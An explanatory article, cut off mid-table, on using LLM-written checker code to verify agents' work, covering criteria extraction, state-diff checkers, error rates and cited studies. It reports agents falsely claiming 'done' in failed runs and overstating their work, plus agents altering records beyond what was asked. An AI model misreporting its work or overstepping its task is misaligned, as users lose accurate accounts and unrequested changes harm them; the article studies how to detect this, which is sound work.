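# Using LLM-written checker functions to verify an agent's outputs

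## What a generated checker is and how the procedure runs

A generated checker is code that a language model writes to test whether an AI system did what a user asked. Developers use such checkers mainly on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run code, edit files or change records in a booking system. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes the underlying loop, in which the model thinks, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again until a stop condition holds. Often the stop condition is only that the model has stopped calling tools and has written a closing message.

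A user with a travel account asks an agent: "Cancel my two March bookings and save a spreadsheet of the refunds, sorted by date, with the total in the last row." The agent later replies that everything is done. The user can believe the reply or check the account and the file, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Generated checking is intended as a third option. Other model calls turn the request into criteria (conditions that the output must meet) and write code to test them. A program then runs the code on the agent's output and sends the results to the user or back to the agent.

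### Why "done" is weak evidence

Engineering guidance from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often agents claimed to have completed an action in runs that failed. In the main dataset, customer-service agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs on a simulated benchmark, where a program compares the final state of the environment with the expected one. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent's closing message said that an action had been completed. One typical message confirmed a $686 refund that was not in the database. The share was 45–48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify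 the state independently. Advani offers independent checking only as a hypothesis for this difference, since telecom was the only domain that allowed it. On a second benchmark, which used personal-app tasks and much older models, agents that gave an explicit status wrote "success" in 75.8% of their failures.

These percentages are shares of the failed runs, and most runs succeeded. The 616 false announcements are about 6% of all the customer-service runs, so "done" was right far more often than wrong. But users need to know when a run has failed, and "done" was a poor guide to that.

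Agents can wrongly claim success even when they have evidence of failure. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, and 82.1% of the failed episodes with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended in a claim of completion. A fresh model that received only the final frames, which the agent had also received, recognized 70.2% and 80.9% of those false claims, respectively. Agents can also be overconfident when they forecast their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success and found that some predicted 77% but achieved 22%.

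The best numbers for ordinary work outside benchmarks come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Of 435 annotated work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. A report on finished work can still misstate a count or a cause, so 37% is not the rate at which tasks failed. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were false or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one of these cases, an agent did merge changes, pass 225 tests and push a branch, then reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, so the user still did not have what they had requested.

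A developer could give the transcript to a model judge, a language model that reads an output and gives a verdict without running checking code. Advani tested five judges with several prompts on the customer-service runs. None scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving them the full task specification did not help. They rated transcripts with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of what had happened. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better. The judges also saw only a record of the run, whereas checking code can query the database or open the file.

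### The three steps

The table gives the procedure in its strict form, in which nobody who writes a test has seen the output.

| Step | Who does it | What they receive | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A model call | The request and the rules of the task | A list of conditions |
| Checker code | Another model call | The request, the criteria, access to the environment, the format in which outputs will arrive | Code that returns pass or fail |
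| Report | A program that runs the code | The agent's output: files, records, messages, sometimes the log of tool calls | Results for the agent or the user |

*VeriCUA* (2026) presents a system for checking agents that operate computers and phones, and prints the prompt it uses to generate criteria. The model must break the task into single checkable requirements about the final state, and must not invent requirements about the steps taken to reach it. For a phone task, "brightness setting equals maximum" is a proper criterion, but "user opened settings" is not.

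*Checker code.* *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checkers for agent tasks, identifies a typical error in writing them. The coding agent explores its environment and assumes that the checker will find the same things, but the checker runs later and on different evidence. *Veritas* therefore gives the coding agent a list of the inputs the checker will have and the type of evidence each one provides. If nothing on the list can show whether the agent being checked met a requirement, the coding agent must declare that requirement unchecked and may not make up a substitute. A user who reads "all checks passed" needs to know which requirements were not checked.

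The finished checker's input depends on the task. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models write checkers, the checker for a tool-calling task gets the text of the calls and their arguments. For a task that changes records, it usually gets the interaction log, and for a software repair, it gets the proposed change and a copy of the repository. The model writing the checker gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, but no reference answer. It can invent sample outputs and test its draft on them, but it has no other evidence of how the checker behaves.

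*Report.* A useful report gives a result for each criterion with the evidence behind it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a house-fund report, and the agent answers "Done—report updated." The log behind that answer has 51 events, and the checking system goes through 30 criteria. Some concern a stored value, such as the savings goal. Others concern whether the report matches data that the agent retrieved, or whether the agent consulted a particular account before giving a total. The system marks each criterion met or unmet and returns a receipt that records the evidence.

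Sometimes the code gives no answer because it crashes, runs out of time, or needs a service that is down. A report should show this result as undecided, not as a pass or a fail. Yin and colleagues warn that a checker can catch its own internal error and return "fail", which looks like a verdict even though the checker may never have completed the intended test.

Many real systems relax the strict form. If the agent that did the work also supplies the criteria, the checkers or both, the procedure is self-verification. A check is independent if its author neither produced the work nor saw the reasoning behind it.

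### What people do with the verdict

The simplest use of a checker's result is to report it to the user. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, once a user had challenged an agent's false claim that it was done, sorting it out took a median of three more user turns and 5.5 minutes of recorded agent time (the means were 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes). These figures cover only the false claims that users caught.

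A verdict can also go back to the agent so it can try again. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a reviewing model runs the delivered work and fills in a checklist of requirements, results and evidence. The agent then receives the reviewer's feedback word for word. The reviewer is instructed to describe the concrete gap between the requirement and the output, and not to tell the agent to rewrite working code. The second instruction matters because an agent that gets a mistaken "fail" may break something that was right. Such a loop also needs a way to end without success. Macedo's rule is that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success.

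Retrying helps only if the check tests whether the task was completed, because each action can succeed while the task fails. In *RUIBench*, automatically retrying failed actions lowered the share of failed episodes that ended with the agent claiming completion from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the agents completed no more tasks than before.

A developer who has several attempts at the same task can use checkers to choose among them. This is easier for a checker, which only has to rank a good attempt above a bad one. But if the checker fails every attempt, its results don't help the developer decide which to keep.

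The last use is selecting training data. A model produces many outputs, and those that pass the checkers become examples for the next round of training. Here no user looks at the individual verdicts. Yin and colleagues warn that a faulty checker can repeatedly reward a violation or discard a valid solution, so a single error in the code can affect many examples.

### Two errors and two rates

A checker can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a pass on an output that does not meet the request, and a false rejection is a fail on an output that does. Suppose that people have carefully inspected 100 outputs and found 70 correct and 30 wrong, and that a checker then gives these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

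| | Checker passes it | Checker fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output meets the request | 56 | 14 (false rejections) | 70 |
| Output does not meet it | 3 (false passes) | 27 | 30 |

The acceptance rate, or true positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, here 56 of 70, or 80%. The rejection rate, or true negative rate, is the share of wrong outputs that it fails, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Yin and colleagues count undecided results in the denominators but not the numerators, so a checker that crashes half the time cannot score well just by being right the other half.

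A checker's rejection rate on wrong outputs means little without its pass rate on correct ones, and vice versa. On one booking-cancellation task in *VerifierBench*, GPT-5.6-sol wrote two checkers, each in a different harness (the program that manages an agent's model calls and tools). Both rejected all 20 wrong outputs, but one passed all 7 correct outputs and the other passed none. A developer who had tested them only on wrong outputs would have found them equally good.

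### Where the right answer comes from

Software testers faced the problem of knowing whether an output is correct long before language models. If a program that squares numbers is given a 3 and returns a 9, the tester still needs a way to know that 9 is right. Testers call this a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Researchers had worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of that work produced the expected answers.

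Barr and colleagues define the two kinds of error logically. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that the behaviour is right according to an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that never errs. The oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), meaning it gives no false passes. It is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning it gives no false rejections. A checker that fails every output is therefore sound but useless. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, and nobody can know *G* except in trivial cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes that oracles are heuristics, useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

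A written specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle, and a crash is obvious enough to count as a fault without either. When none of these is available, Barr and colleagues name the human as the final source, relying on an informal sense of what the system is for. Generated checking replaces that human judgment with a model's reading of the request. The checker's code may run without errors and give the same verdict every time, but its standard for a right answer is still one model's interpretation of a sentence or two from the user.

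### Origins

The direct ancestor is *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a method for choosing among a model's attempts at a small programming problem. One language model writes up to 100 solutions and, separately, a set of tests. *CodeT* runs every solution on every test, groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by the number of solutions times the number of tests passed. Two solutions that pass the same three tests score 6, so they beat a lone solution that passes four. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the method raised the share that the model solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder competition problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The method assumes that the model samples solutions and tests independently and that wrong solutions rarely agree. These are strong assumptions when one model writes both from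 the same problem statement, which it may have misread.

Two years later, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, moved from programming problems to instructions in plain language, such as to keep a reply within 20 characters. In their system, AutoIF, a model writes several checking functions for each instruction and several test cases for the functions. A function is kept only if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case only if more than half of the functions agree with it. The model then translates each remaining function back into an instruction, and the system drops the pair if the translation contradicts the original. Replies that pass the functions become training data, and Alibaba used the method for its Qwen2-Instruct models. AutoIF discards any instruction that has no working function, which a checker of a real user's request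 cannot do. The same year, Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications*, used a separate agent to write the criteria.

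## Turning a request into criteria

Mistakes in the list of criteria carry through to the verdict. No checker will test a condition missing from the list, and even a correctly written checker will enforce a condition the user never set if the list includes it.

### What belongs on the list

Some conditions are in the request itself. The travel user asked for a spreadsheet, sorted by date, with the total in the last row, and a model can copy these conditions out almost word for word. Others follow from the situation. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models write criteria, gives two examples. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, though neither request mentions these things. When an agent can change records, the most important implied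 condition is usually that the agent must change nothing beyond what was requested, and users rarely write this down.

The rules of the environment add conditions that the user may not know. *Veritas* gives the example of a refund, where company policy requires the agent to get confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. The system therefore includes a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, removing the library cut agreement with the official verdicts from 0.787 to 0.472, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, few developers will have a library that fits their tasks so well, because the airline and banking entries came from the same benchmark's other tasks and policy documents.

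In one airline task, a customer with silver membership wanted a basic-economy flight with her full free baggage allowance, which was one bag under the policy. The agent writing the checker did not have the policy. It searched the database, found that no basic-economy reservation included a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its checker rejected a correct booking. With the library, the agent found that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy, guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, and wrote the right criterion. Since this was still a guess, a developer who has the policy should give it to the model that writes the criteria.

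The list also needs a rule for combining the results. Usually every criterion must hold, so adding one can only make the verdict stricter. If six checkers each accept 95% of correct outputs and err independently, together they accept 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Unnecessary criteria can therefore cause many correct outputs to be rejected, even when each checker rejects only a few.

Sometimes either of two conditions is enough. The travel user's spreadsheet, for example, could be an Excel or CSV file. But each alternative a checker accepts can also let wrong outputs pass. In a banking task from *Veritas*, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. One checker accepted either a new entry in the bank's verification history or a conversation in which the customer gave her details. It passed a run that had the conversation but no entry, while the official checker failed that run.

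A criterion may also apply only under certain conditions. If one of the March bookings is non-refundable, the spreadsheet needs no refund for it. A model that writes the criterion "the file lists two refunds" has made a conditional requirement absolute.

### Six criteria for the travel request

The travel request yields six criteria, all of which must hold:

| | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account shows both March bookings as cancelled | "Cancel my two March bookings" |
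| 2 | No other booking has changed | Implied: the user named only these two |
| 3 | The refunds in the file match those in the booking system | "the refunds", read as the real amounts |
| 4 | The file opens as a spreadsheet | "save a spreadsheet" |
| 5 | The refund rows are in date order | "sorted by date" |
| 6 | The last row holds the correct total | "with the total in the last row" |

A file can meet either the third or the sixth criterion and fail the other. It might list the wrong refunds but add them up correctly, or list the right refunds but give the wrong total.

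A model that works only from the user's words is most likely to leave out the second criterion. Suppose the user also has a booking in April, and the agent cancels it along with the two in March and lists all three refunds in the file. The five remaining checks still pass, because both March bookings are cancelled, the amounts match the booking system, the file opens, the rows are in order, and the total is right. They would also pass if the agent instead changed the date or the passenger on the April booking.

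Testing the second criterion requires a copy of the account from before the agent started. If the developer did not save one, the report should list the criterion as unchecked.

### AgentEval: testing criteria by repetition and damage

The criteria-writing agent from 2024 belongs to AgentEval, a system of three agents that all run on GPT-4. The critic proposes criteria, each with a scale, based on a description of the task and, optionally, pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. "Clarity", for example, runs from "not clear" to "very clear". The quantifier is a model judge that places an attempt on each scale. The verifier tests the criteria and discards the unreliable ones. *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment* (Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of the system a few months earlier, when it had only the critic and the quantifier.

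Arabzadeh and colleagues tested AgentEval on 120 hard competition mathematics problems and 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. For mathematics, the critic proposed clarity, efficiency, error analysis and completeness. These criteria describe the quality of an explanation, so they suit a developer comparing solvers but not a user who needs to know whether a booking was cancelled.

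The verifier first tests for stability. The critic runs 50 times with different random seeds, another model call merges the lists, and a program removes near-duplicates such as "problem difficulty" and "problem complexity". After enough runs, few new criteria appear. The quantifier then scores the same attempts repeatedly, and the verifier computes each criterion's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Almost all the average coefficients were around 0.5 or lower, which the researchers considered robust. That standard is generous, because on a scale from 0 to 4 with a mean of 2, a coefficient of 0.5 is a standard deviation of one whole grade for the same piece of work.

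The second test is for discrimination. When 25% of the sentences were deleted from each solution, the scores fell for most criteria. The researchers also compared successful with failed attempts. "Error analysis" scores did not consistently separate the two, and in the household tasks "task understanding" scores were nearly the same for both.

Both tests help discard bad criteria, but passing them is weak evidence that a criterion is good. The merged list for mathematics includes a "reliability" scale on which "distrusted" earns two points and "trusted" none. A model can apply a reversed scale consistently, so the stability test would miss the mistake. Deleting a quarter of the text is a crude change, and a criterion can detect it but still miss one wrong number in a complete answer. Neither test can find a condition that the critic never proposed, and the study had no human evaluation that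 might have found one.

### EvalGen: matching criteria to a user's grades

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that involves developers in creating checks for a prompt they run on many inputs. A model reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. Some are Python functions and others are prompts for a model judge. While EvalGen generates and runs the candidates, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

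EvalGen uses these grades to choose one assertion for each criterion. Let *C*, the coverage, be the share of bad outputs that at least one assertion fails, and let *F*, the false failure rate, be the share of good outputs that at least one assertion fails. *C* is then the rejection rate of the whole set and 1 − *F* its acceptance rate. Their harmonic mean is the alignment score:

alignment = 2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

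The tool scores single candidates the same way and keeps the best one that stays below a limit on false failures. It treats a thumbs-up as a pass on every criterion. A thumbs-down is less informative because it doesn't show which criterion the output violated.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that uses no human input on the criteria. They graded two sets of outputs themselves and gave EvalGen only 16 grades from each. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, but EvalGen needed three assertions and SPADE five. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four assertions, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. Human input improved the list of assertions, but the list was still a poor filter. The researchers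 also chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and other users might have chosen worse ones.

The more important finding was that grading outputs changed people's criteria for grading them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they observed it when nine practitioners used the tool on a prompt that extracted names of people and organizations from tweets. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Five participants both added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. In one case of reinterpretation, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

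Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria in advance, which is a problem for the strict procedure, where the list is complete before anyone has seen an output. *CriticGen* (2026) offers some support for their conclusion. Human raters compared a fixed list of nine criteria with criteria that a model had written after seeing an answer. On a five-point scale, the tailored criteria scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, while the fixed ones scored 3.33 and 4.03. But the fixed list was not tailored to the question either, so seeing the answer may explain only part of the difference.

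Seeing outputs can also lead people to adjust their standards to fit them, so Zhang and colleagues did not show their human annotators any responses. The change from "every" to "most" may have been such an adjustment. If the agent's work can loosen the criteria, the agent is partly setting the standard it is judged by. A reasonable compromise is to write the list first, allow additions once the output exists, and loosen a criterion only if the user agrees.

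### Four kinds of error

A criterion can be missing, invented, too narrow or too vague. Human-written tests go wrong in these ways too. Each error has its own sign:

| Error | In the travel example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing about other bookings | A wrong output passes every check |
| Invented | "The agent emailed the spreadsheet to the user" | A correct output fails, and neither the request nor the rules support the criterion |
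| Too narrow | "Dates have the form YYYY-MM-DD" | Correct outputs in one form pass, and permitted variants fail |
| Too vague | "The spreadsheet is well organized" | Two people, or two checkers, disagree about the same output |

*Missing criteria* are the hardest to notice, because the report looks the same as it would for good work. In a task from *Veritas*, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. One checker tested only whether the program ran properly and returned a point on the plate. The placeholder program supplied with the task always returned the center, and it passed because no criterion required the program to locate the damage.

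Zhang and colleagues measure omissions by comparing a model's list with a human one. Recall is the share of the human criteria that the model's list covers, and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's criteria that match none of the human ones. If a model wrote five criteria for the travel request and four of them matched four of the six above, its recall would be 67% and its hallucination rate 20%. Both numbers depend on the human list being complete, since a sensible criterion that the people overlooked counts as a hallucination. *RubricRAG* (2026) adds a measure of redundancy, the share of criterion pairs that are too similar. Duplicate criteria make a report look better supported than it is, since one fact can produce three passes.

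Zhang and colleagues asked model judges to pick the better of two responses in 1,147 hard cases. The judges were 27 points more accurate with human criteria than with criteria they had written themselves. The researchers chose cases in which the worse response looked better, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap to models' tendency to favor surface features, such as format and length, and neglect implied constraints, such as whether a plan is feasible or safe. For the travel request, such a model would write the criteria about the file and miss the one about the April booking.

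*Invented criteria* often begin as reasonable precautions. Yin and colleagues describe a banking task in which a model wrote a checker that tried to rule out unrelated changes by rejecting every run that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list omitted a tool that only looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that tool, so the checker rejected them all.

A model may also invent the expected answer. In a protein task from *Veritas*, the agent had to predict which positions in six sequences carry an unnamed feature. Two checkers written by different models each worked out its own answer and required an exact match. Both answers were wrong, so both checkers rejected the only correct output. The checkers that *Veritas* produced tested only the format and one necessary property, and they accepted the correct output. They would also accept many wrong answers in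 the right form, but the test set contained none, because its wrong outputs were all missing or damaged files.

*Criteria that are too narrow* start from a real requirement but reject valid ways of meeting it. In a retail task, the checker had to identify three office items, but its keyword list did not include headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine correct solutions. Other checkers that Yin and colleagues examined accepted currencies only as ISO codes or device identifiers only as numbers. They found such unjustified checks in 16 checkers for 12 tasks, which they had picked to explain known failures, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

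Precise code can make it hard to notice that a criterion is too vague. All nine participants in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted entities. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all if a tweet contained #Nike. Another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. Both received the same function, which looked for the "#" character. Its results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading could not have fixed this, because every candidate function was based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

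### Catching the errors before the code exists

The easiest precaution is to trace each criterion to its source. Yin and colleagues recommend linking each one to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment, though they did not test how much this helps. The model that writes the list can quote the source of each criterion, as in the table of six criteria, and a program can check that the quoted words appear there. If a criterion has no source, the model probably invented it. Matching each phrase of the request to a criterion also reveals explicit demands that the list omits.

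Tracing a criterion to its source works less well when the source exists but the model has misread it. The criterion of zero free bags would have passed this check because the customer did mention her free allowance, although the number had no source. The link to the source should therefore cover the values in a criterion as well as its topic. Implied conditions need separate treatment because there are no words to trace them to. Asking "what must stay as it was?" for every task that changes records would produce the second travel criterion.

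To avoid overly narrow criteria, *Veritas* requires the model to check, before writing each test, whether a correct output in a different but equivalent form would pass, and to relax or remove the test if not. This is one of nine authoring rules. Removing all nine cut agreement on τ²-bench from 0.787 to 0.250, a larger drop than removing the rule library caused. Without them, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct outputs.

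Asking the user to confirm the list brings in the only person who knows what the request meant. In the EvalGen study, eight of nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched their own. Participants typically deleted some and added one or two. Reading the list is a better way to find invented criteria than missing ones, which aren't on the page. The hashtag case also shows that a user can approve a sentence that the model has understood differently. An example exposes this kind of misunderstanding better than a definition does. A user who reads "this file would fail because it lists #Nike" is more likely to correct the model than one who reads "no hashtags".

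People also disagree with one another about whether an output meets a criterion. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) had people write the criteria for agents that solved arithmetic word problems step by step, then asked three crowd workers to label each of 1,975 steps. The workers had the criteria in front of them, but all three agreed on only 973 steps. Since people disagree this often even about arithmetic, one person's approval does not settle what a criterion means.

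The remaining option is to have a second model extract criteria from the same request without seeing the first list. Zhang and colleagues used a similar process with people, in which two annotators wrote criteria separately and a senior reviewer reconciled them. The second extraction should come from a different model because rerunning the same one may add little. AgentEval's critic produced fewer and fewer new criteria when it was rerun, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that model-written criteria are consistent within one model but vary considerably between models. Using two models will therefore produce many differences to sort through, most of them in wording. A match between the lists is weak evidence of completeness, since both models may miss the same implied condition.

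The three methods can be combined by showing the user only the questions that the other two don't resolve. Tracing removes criteria without a source, and the second list shows where the request has more than one reading. In the travel example, that might leave two questions: whether "March bookings" means trips in March or bookings made in March, and whether to sort by the date of the trip or of the refund. The user should see the first question before the agent cancels anything.

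## Writing the checker code and choosing what code should check

Each criterion on the list needs evidence, and either code or a model judge to check it against that evidence. The evidence comes first because it determines whether code can do the check. For example, code can easily check that "the refund rows are in date order" if it can open the spreadsheet, but not if it has only the agent's closing message.

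### What a checker can inspect

An agent's run can leave four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What code can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Length, format, required words, stated figures | Whether the work described in the text took place |
| Record of tool calls | Which tools the agent called, in what order and with what values | Whether the calls had the intended effect |
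| Resulting state | What the database or files now contain and, with an earlier copy, what changed | What the agent told or asked the user, and changes that it later reversed |
| Code change | Which lines changed and, if the checker runs the program, how it behaves | Behavior that no test exercises |

*Final text* is the right evidence when the text is the product, as with an essay. It is the weakest evidence for actions, so *Veritas* compares the state before and after the run whenever that can settle a requirement. The checker uses the transcript only for what the state cannot show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before making a refund.

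*Tool calls* show what the agent attempted. A checker that looks for particular calls may reject an agent that reached the same result another way. The format of the recorded calls can also cause errors. Yin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol's failed checker for the booking cancellation required the raw text of the calls to be valid JSON, although it also received the calls in parsed form.

The final state of the environment is the best evidence of whether an agent did what it was told, provided the checker knows what that state should be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final database with an expected one for each task. This catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, and further checks cover what the database cannot show. A new request doesn't come with an expected database, but the model writing the checker can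 sometimes produce one. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checker for a retail exchange that Yin and colleagues examined, it first carried out the exchange in the test environment and recorded the result. Its checker accepted all nine correct solutions. In a different harness, the same model wrote a checker that relied on replaying an exchange it had never managed to run, and this checker accepted none of them.

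Checkers for such tasks are also harder to write. The acceptance rate, averaged over 19 models, was 79.2% on tool-call tasks but only 27.7% on state tasks. The tasks differed in other ways too, and many of the state checkers had to replay a log to determine the state. It is better to give the checker the database itself when possible.

A checker for *code changes* can read the change or run the changed program. A checker that reads the change may wrongly restrict where the fix can be. For example, two checkers for a repair to Matplotlib, a plotting library, prohibited changes in a folder containing the code for 3D axes, although the task allowed them. Each checker rejected all four correct repairs. Running the program's tests avoids this problem, but the code that reads the test results can also be wrong, for example by counting skipped tests as passes.

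### Code for one criterion

State checks often confirm only that the requested change was made. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a task in which an agent had to create one problem record but created two. The run counted as a success because the code checked only whether a matching record existed. In another task, the agent only had to read a GitLab feed token, but three of the four models tried to replace it instead.

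The second travel criterion, that no other booking has changed, is meant to catch this kind of error. In the code below, `before` and `after` are copies of the account's bookings from before and after the run, stored by booking number. `to_cancel` is the set of numbers of the two March bookings. A model might write this first version:

```python
def no_other_booking_changed(before, after, to_cancel):
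    for number, old in before.items():
        if number not in to_cancel:
            if after[number]["status"] != old["status"]:
                return False
    return True
```

This function catches an agent that cancels the April booking, but it compares only the status. If the agent moves the April trip to May, the booking is still "confirmed" and the check passes. The function also goes through only the bookings that existed beforehand, so it doesn't check new ones. If the agent deletes the April record, the lookup crashes, and the result is undecided when it should be a fail.

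Adding a condition for each of these cases would leave the next one open. It is safer to start from every difference and allow only the expected ones. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, does this for whole databases. Its program lists every record that the agent added, deleted or updated. Each change must match an expected change or involve only fields on an ignore list, and any other change fails the task. The corrected function applies the same idea to the bookings:

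```python
IGNORED = {"last_viewed"}  # changes whenever someone opens a booking

def other_bookings(bookings, to_cancel):
    return {
        number: {k: v for k, v in booking.items() if k not in IGNORED}
        for number, booking in bookings.items()
        if number not in to_cancel
    }

def no_other_booking_changed(before, after, to_cancel):
    for account in (before, after):
        if not to_cancel.issubset(account):
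            raise ValueError("incomplete copy of the account")
    return other_bookings(before, to_cancel) == other_bookings(after, to_cancel)
```

The two versions give these results:

| What the agent did, besides cancelling the March bookings | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Cancelled the April booking | Fail | Fail |
| Moved the April trip to May | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
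| Made a new booking | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| Deleted the April record | Crash | Fail |

The `ValueError` covers a failed database query. Without it, two empty copies would compare as equal, and the function would report that nothing had changed. The program that runs the checker should record the error as undecided.

The booking numbers in `to_cancel` must come from the request and the earlier copy of the account. If they came from the agent's own list of what it cancelled, an agent that mistook the April booking for a March one would pass. The ignore list must be short but not empty. If it left out `last_viewed`, the function would reject any agent that opened the April booking to check its date. If it included `departure_date`, the function would miss the move to May.

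The corrected version still compares only bookings, so it would miss a change to the user's saved payment card. Comparing the whole account would catch that, but the checker would then also need to allow the legitimate effects of a cancellation, such as new refund entries. The checker would also pass an agent that cancelled the April booking and then restored it exactly. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions*, two writes that restore the original value leave no difference between the earlier and later states. If the temporary cancellation matters, perhaps because the user lost a seat for an hour, the checker also needs the event log, which would show both writes.

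### NSVIF step by step

Code can check all six travel criteria, but many requests mix countable conditions with matters of tone or meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that checks a text against the instruction that produced it by dividing such requests between code and a model judge.

In one of their examples, the instruction asks for a text on the benefits of agile project management in a pessimistic tone. The text must include ten keywords and have about 540 words, give or take 10, not counting title lines. NSVIF handles it in six steps:

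1. **Extraction.** A model lists the constraints, with a one-sentence summary of each, and writes a logical formula for how they combine. The prompt prohibits implied constraints, so for the travel request NSVIF would leave out the criterion about other bookings.
2. **Sorting.** A model labels each constraint as logical if simple Python code can check it and as semantic otherwise. Here the word count and the keywords are logical, while the topic and the tone are semantic. Doubtful cases count as semantic.
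3. **Planning.** For each constraint, the model describes what the checker takes in, what it returns and how it should behave. For the word count, it should skip lines that start with "#", count the remaining words and compare the total with the range from 530 to 550.
4. **Writing.** A second prompt turns the plan into a self-contained Python program for a logical constraint, or into a yes-or-no question to a model judge for a semantic one.
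5. **Running and repair.** If a program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. If they all fail, a model judge decides the constraint instead.
6. **Combination.** A model writes a program for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The result is a pass or a fail, along with an explanation that names the violated constraint.

The text in the example had only 239 words, so the word-count program should fail it however gloomy the tone is.

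This procedure departs from the strict form because the model has access to the text while it plans and writes the checks, so it could fit a check to the text that the check is supposed to test. The fallback in the fifth step is also questionable. A crash should give an undecided result, but NSVIF uses a judge's opinion instead, even though it had already classified the question as better suited to code.

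The prompt for the last step contains an error that developers should not copy. It tells the model to declare every constraint true and then add the actual result. When a constraint fails, Z3 receives both "A is true" and "A is false", which is a contradiction, so the verdict is always a fail, whatever the formula. If the travel user would accept either an Excel or a CSV file, a program that followed this instruction would reject a CSV file for not being an Excel file. Every instruction in the benchmark requires all of its constraints to be met, so the benchmark's scores would not reveal the problem. Most requests don't need a solver, since ordinary Python can express "both bookings cancelled, and the file is either Excel or CSV".

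### What the code contributed

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 pairs of an instruction and a text, of which 391 texts met their instructions and 429 did not. Each instruction had between two and ten constraints. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1, with errors as shares of all 820 cases:

| Method | False passes | False rejections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 347 (42.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 69.1% |
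| Judge with an optimized prompt | 41 (5.0%) | 173 (21.1%) | 67.1% |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 (14.3%) | 60 (7.3%) | 78.9% |
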